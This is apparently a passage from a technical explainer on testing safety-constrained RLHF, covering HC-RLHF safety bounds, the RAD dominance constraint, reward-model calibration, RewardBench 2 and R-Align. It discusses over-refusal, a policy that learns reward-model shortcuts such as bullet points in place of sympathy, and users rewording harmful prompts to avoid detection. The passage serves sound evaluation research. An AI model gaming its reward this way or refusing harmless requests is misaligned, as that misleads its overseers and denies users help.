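The test also assumes that the sample average is close to normally distributed. This is reasonable for 4,000 answers unless a few rare ones have enormous costs. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only a known range of costs, but it is much more conservative. If costs lie between −20 and 20, it adds 0.68 to the measured average, compared with 0.10 for the normal approximation.

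The most important assumption is that the cost model measures harm correctly. The safety prompts are new, but the cost model is the one the policy trained against, so any harmful answers that it wrongly scores as safe will also pass the test. The cost model's zero point is arbitrary, as in the LARA experiments, because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left out the safety-label terms that Dai and colleagues use. Adding 3 to every cost could therefore turn a pass at τ = 0 into a failure.

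Human labels on the safety answers would fix both problems. The developer would count unsafe answers and calculate the bound on their rate. She can apply the same steps to a penalised reward model, as long as the unsafe answers in the test were not used in training.

#### What the experiments show

The researchers ran the method 30 times with the small language model Qwen2-1.5B, on resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts. Every policy passed the final safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. No failures in 30 independent runs would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just within the guaranteed 10%. But because every policy passed, the experiment mostly shows that the cautious training worked. Policies whose true cost is close to the limit would be a better check of the safety test.

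In another experiment, with Llama-3.2-3B, they trained one policy per method at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while the method of Dai and colleagues met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Dai and colleagues' method might have worked as well if trained with a limit a few points stricter than the target, but the paper does not test this.

The language model GPT-4o-mini also compared the two Llama policies on 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness. It won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

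### Using the same test again

If a model fails its safety test, the obvious response is to change the weight and test again. Suppose each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Models tested on the same answers make many of the same errors, so the true chance is probably lower, but the developer cannot tell by how much. Because she keeps the best of 20 results, the 5% error rate of a single test no longer applies.

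The simplest remedy is a second held-out set, used once for the chosen model. If she can't collect one, she can divide the permitted error among a fixed number of tests. For example, 20 tests with an error of 0.25% each keep the total at 5%. For a test with no violations in 3,000 answers, this raises the upper bound on the violation rate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

This correction works only if she learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. If she reads the answers that caused the failure and adds similar ones to the training data, the next model will probably do better on the test than on new answers. She can still use the old test set to find faults, but she needs a new one to measure the violation rate.

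### Comparing whole cost distributions

A policy can meet a limit on its average cost while its rarest answers become more harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the starting policy.

The comparison sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any position, its costs are "stochastically smaller", a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. In this invented example, each policy gives five answers:

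| | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| New policy | −9 | −7 | −5 | −3 | 14 | −2 |
| Reduction in cost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −10 | 2 |

The new policy meets an average limit of −2, but it fails the dominance test because its worst answer is much more harmful than before.

RAD's training constraint is weaker than dominance. It averages the reductions in cost, counts every increase as zero, and requires the result to be at least κ. In the example the result is 20 / 5, or 4, so the new policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 4 even though its average cost fell by only 2. The fall in average cost equals the averaged reductions minus the averaged increases, so any policy that lowers its average cost by κ also satisfies this constraint. The constraint is therefore no stricter than an ordinary limit on the average.

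Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint alone does not certify dominance. Their guarantee also requires the increases to vanish, which they say typically happens near the end of training. A developer who wants dominance can measure the averaged increases directly (here 10 / 5, or 2) and require them to be close to zero.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst fifth of answers counts, the new policy in the example has a result of zero and fails. The researchers tested seven sets of weights on Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs each, and compared them with the method of Dai and colleagues at a matching average limit. The original cost model judged which answers were safe. GPT-4o-mini judged harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

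| Weights on the sorted costs | Safe answers, cost model (%) | HarmBench wins / losses against Dai and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dai and colleagues) | 93 ± 0 | – |
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | 38.0 / 39.8 |
| Near one position only | 88 ± 10 | 39.6 / 31.8 |
| Highest costs only | 97 ± 0 | 28.6 / 24.9 |
| Rising linearly | 94 ± 3 | 34.2 / 28.9 |
| Wang distortion | 96 ± 0 | 24.7 / 25.5 |
| Power | 96 ± 1 | 30.4 / 20.7 |
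| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | 28.0 / 19.9 |

The paper says that its policies consistently gave a higher share of safe answers, but two of the seven versions did not. The version with equal weights did no better than the average limit, as expected from the algebra. The clearest gains on HarmBench came from the power and exponential weights, which rise towards the highest costs. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

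The version that counted only the highest costs reduced those costs but had a higher average cost than the policy of Dai and colleagues, so a developer has to decide whether the highest costs or the average cost matters more. She also needs a large test to measure rare harms, because the worst 0.1% of 4,000 answers is only four answers.

### Checking the fit against the unpenalised model

A developer can check whether a penalty has damaged the fit by comparing the reward models with and without it on the same held-out pairs. Pairs that both models rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, don't affect the difference in accuracy.

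Suppose the test has 2,000 pairs that don't involve safety. The unpenalised model ranks 1,480 correctly and the penalised one 1,460, a drop of one percentage point. If the developer treated these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points and she could conclude very little. But if the models disagree on only 100 pairs, with the unpenalised model right on 60 and the penalised one on 40, the standard error is √100 / 2,000, or 0.5 points. The 95% upper bound on the loss of accuracy is then about 1.8 points. The penalised model passes if she set a tolerance of 2 points beforehand, and fails if she set one of 1.5. Setting a tolerance is better than looking for a significant difference, because a small test can miss a large loss of accuracy.

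#### Accuracy by type of pair

The developer should repeat this comparison for each type of pair, as Meta did for Llama 2, and include pairs in which the judge preferred an unsafe answer. Even within one type, an average can hide opposite effects. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the penalised model did worse on both the original and the altered safety pairs. But when they only paraphrased the pairs, its accuracy dropped by 3.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the unpenalised model. Subtracting these drops from the original accuracies suggests that the penalised model was about 2 points better on the paraphrased pairs and about 2 points worse on the other altered ones. The penalty helped most with paraphrasing, which it was designed for, and a developer who tested only paraphrased pairs would have missed the lower accuracy on the others.

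#### Calibration

To measure calibration, she groups the held-out pairs by predicted probability and calculates the expected calibration error,

Σ (share of pairs in the group) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

A developer should check calibration separately for safety pairs and ordinary pairs. Suppose a reward model predicts, for each pair in a group, an 80% chance that judges will prefer a particular response, and four fifths of the pairs are ordinary. If judges agree with the model on 85% of the ordinary pairs and 60% of the safety pairs, overall agreement is 80%. The model appears perfectly calibrated across the whole group, but it is underconfident by 5 percentage points on ordinary pairs and overconfident by 20 on safety pairs.

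#### Changed rankings and over-refusal

A developer can detect some damage without collecting new human judgements. She can take harmless prompts, generate several answers to each, and count how often the penalised and unpenalised reward models disagree about the best one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a new random seed alone can change many rankings, so she also needs a baseline count from comparing the unpenalised model with a second one trained from a new seed. If the penalised model changes many more rankings than the new seed does, human judges can compare the affected answers and say whether the changes are improvements.

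Over-refusal needs its own test, made up of harmless prompts that each have one helpful answer and one refusal. The original *RewardBench* (2024) includes examples of this kind. The developer counts how often each model scores the refusal higher. The gap between the two scores also matters, because a penalty that narrows the helpful answer's lead may push the policy towards refusals before any ranking changes.

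### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks take little effort to add to a developer's own tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% come from real users and had not appeared in earlier evaluations. In most categories each prompt has four answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

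The safety category has 450 prompts, and the best model in the paper's main ranking scored 96.9% on it. For each prompt, one answer declines the request and three comply with it. A reward model that always scored refusals highest would therefore get full marks, so this category cannot detect over-refusal. A developer who used it to choose a safety weight would tend to make the penalty too heavy.

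Another category, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 2.1, "green" 1.9 and "brown" 0.5. The correct answers differ by 0.2, and "green" is 1.4 above "brown", so the model passes. This test is useful for detecting arbitrary preferences, but it can't replace a calibration test, because halving every score would not change the result.

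A benchmark also stops being an independent check when developers tune models to it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark agreed less closely for existing models than for reward models the team had trained. They suggest that some existing models may have been fitted to the older version.

### Whether benchmark scores predict trained policies

How well a benchmark score predicts the quality of answers depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, using each to choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven general benchmarks. The average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is strong evidence that the score predicts general ability, as the seven benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, instruction-following, knowledge and similar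 skills. But none of them measures safety, so the result does not show that a high safety score leads to safer answers.

The relationship was much weaker for policies trained with 17 of the reward models. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or if their training prompts came from different sources. A penalised reward model and its unpenalised counterpart normally share a base model and prompts, so any such mismatch with the policy affects both equally. But a penalty may lower the benchmark score by a few points without visibly changing the policy's general ability, or leave the score unchanged and still do harm.

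Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such harm in *R-Align*. They trained one policy with each of two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing the better answer. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

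To explain the difference, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether the reasons in each correct judgement matched a reference explanation. Depending on the benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave the wrong reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model. A reward model may, for instance, choose a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points, and a policy trained on its scores can then learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

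Across the reward models compared, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies, while the share of judgements with both the right choice and the right reasons had one of 0.92 to 0.96. The comparison seems to have included only seven reward models, with accuracies in a narrow range, so the low correlations are very uncertain. The one policy that collapsed could account for much of the high correlations.

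Lai and colleagues then trained a generative reward model by rewarding it only when its choice and its reasons were both right. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the larger version reached 76.3%, compared with 75.5% when training rewarded the choice alone, and the share of correct choices with wrong reasons fell from 46.9% to 29.2%. Policies trained with this reward model were also better on average. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so it has no written reasons to check, but altered test pairs like those of Wu and colleagues can expose some of the same shortcuts.

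*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for adapting answers to individual users, also found only weak correlations between benchmark scores and results. Its own scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with the results of trained policies, while two rival benchmarks ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. All these values are possible in a ranking of only six models. If there were six, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the paper is weak evidence for or against benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier reported a negative correlation between the best reward models' RewardBench scores and the results of policies trained with them.

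### Testing the trained policy's own answers

Checks on a reward model often use answers from the policy before training, but training changes which answers are common. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, training raised the share of answers with a wrongly favoured phrase from 0.1% to about 96%. A test on 3,000 of the starting policy's answers would include about three with the phrase, too few to affect the accuracy or the calibration error. The same test on the trained policy's answers would include nearly 2,900.

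The developer therefore has to repeat both kinds of check after policy training. For safety, she gives the policy new prompts, has people label its answers, and calculates an upper bound on the share that are unsafe. HC-RLHF already takes its test answers from the finished policy but lacks the independent labels. For the fit, she asks judges to compare pairs of the policy's new answers and measures how well the penalised and unpenalised reward models predict the verdicts. If the penalised model predicted the old comparisons well but fails on these, the policy has shifted towards answers that the model scores unreliably. She can then use the new comparisons in the next round of training, as Dai and colleagues did, but she needs fresh ones for the next test.

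The guarantee of HC-RLHF assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common or that users may reword them to avoid detection. Suppose 2% of the test prompts are harmful, and the policy gives unsafe answers to 5% of those and to none of the others. The overall unsafe rate is 0.1%. If the share of harmful prompts rises to 20%, the rate rises to 1%, even though the policy hasn't changed. Reporting separate bounds for harmful and harmless prompts lets a developer recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. Reworded prompts may also raise the 5% rate, and measuring that requires a test on recent prompts.
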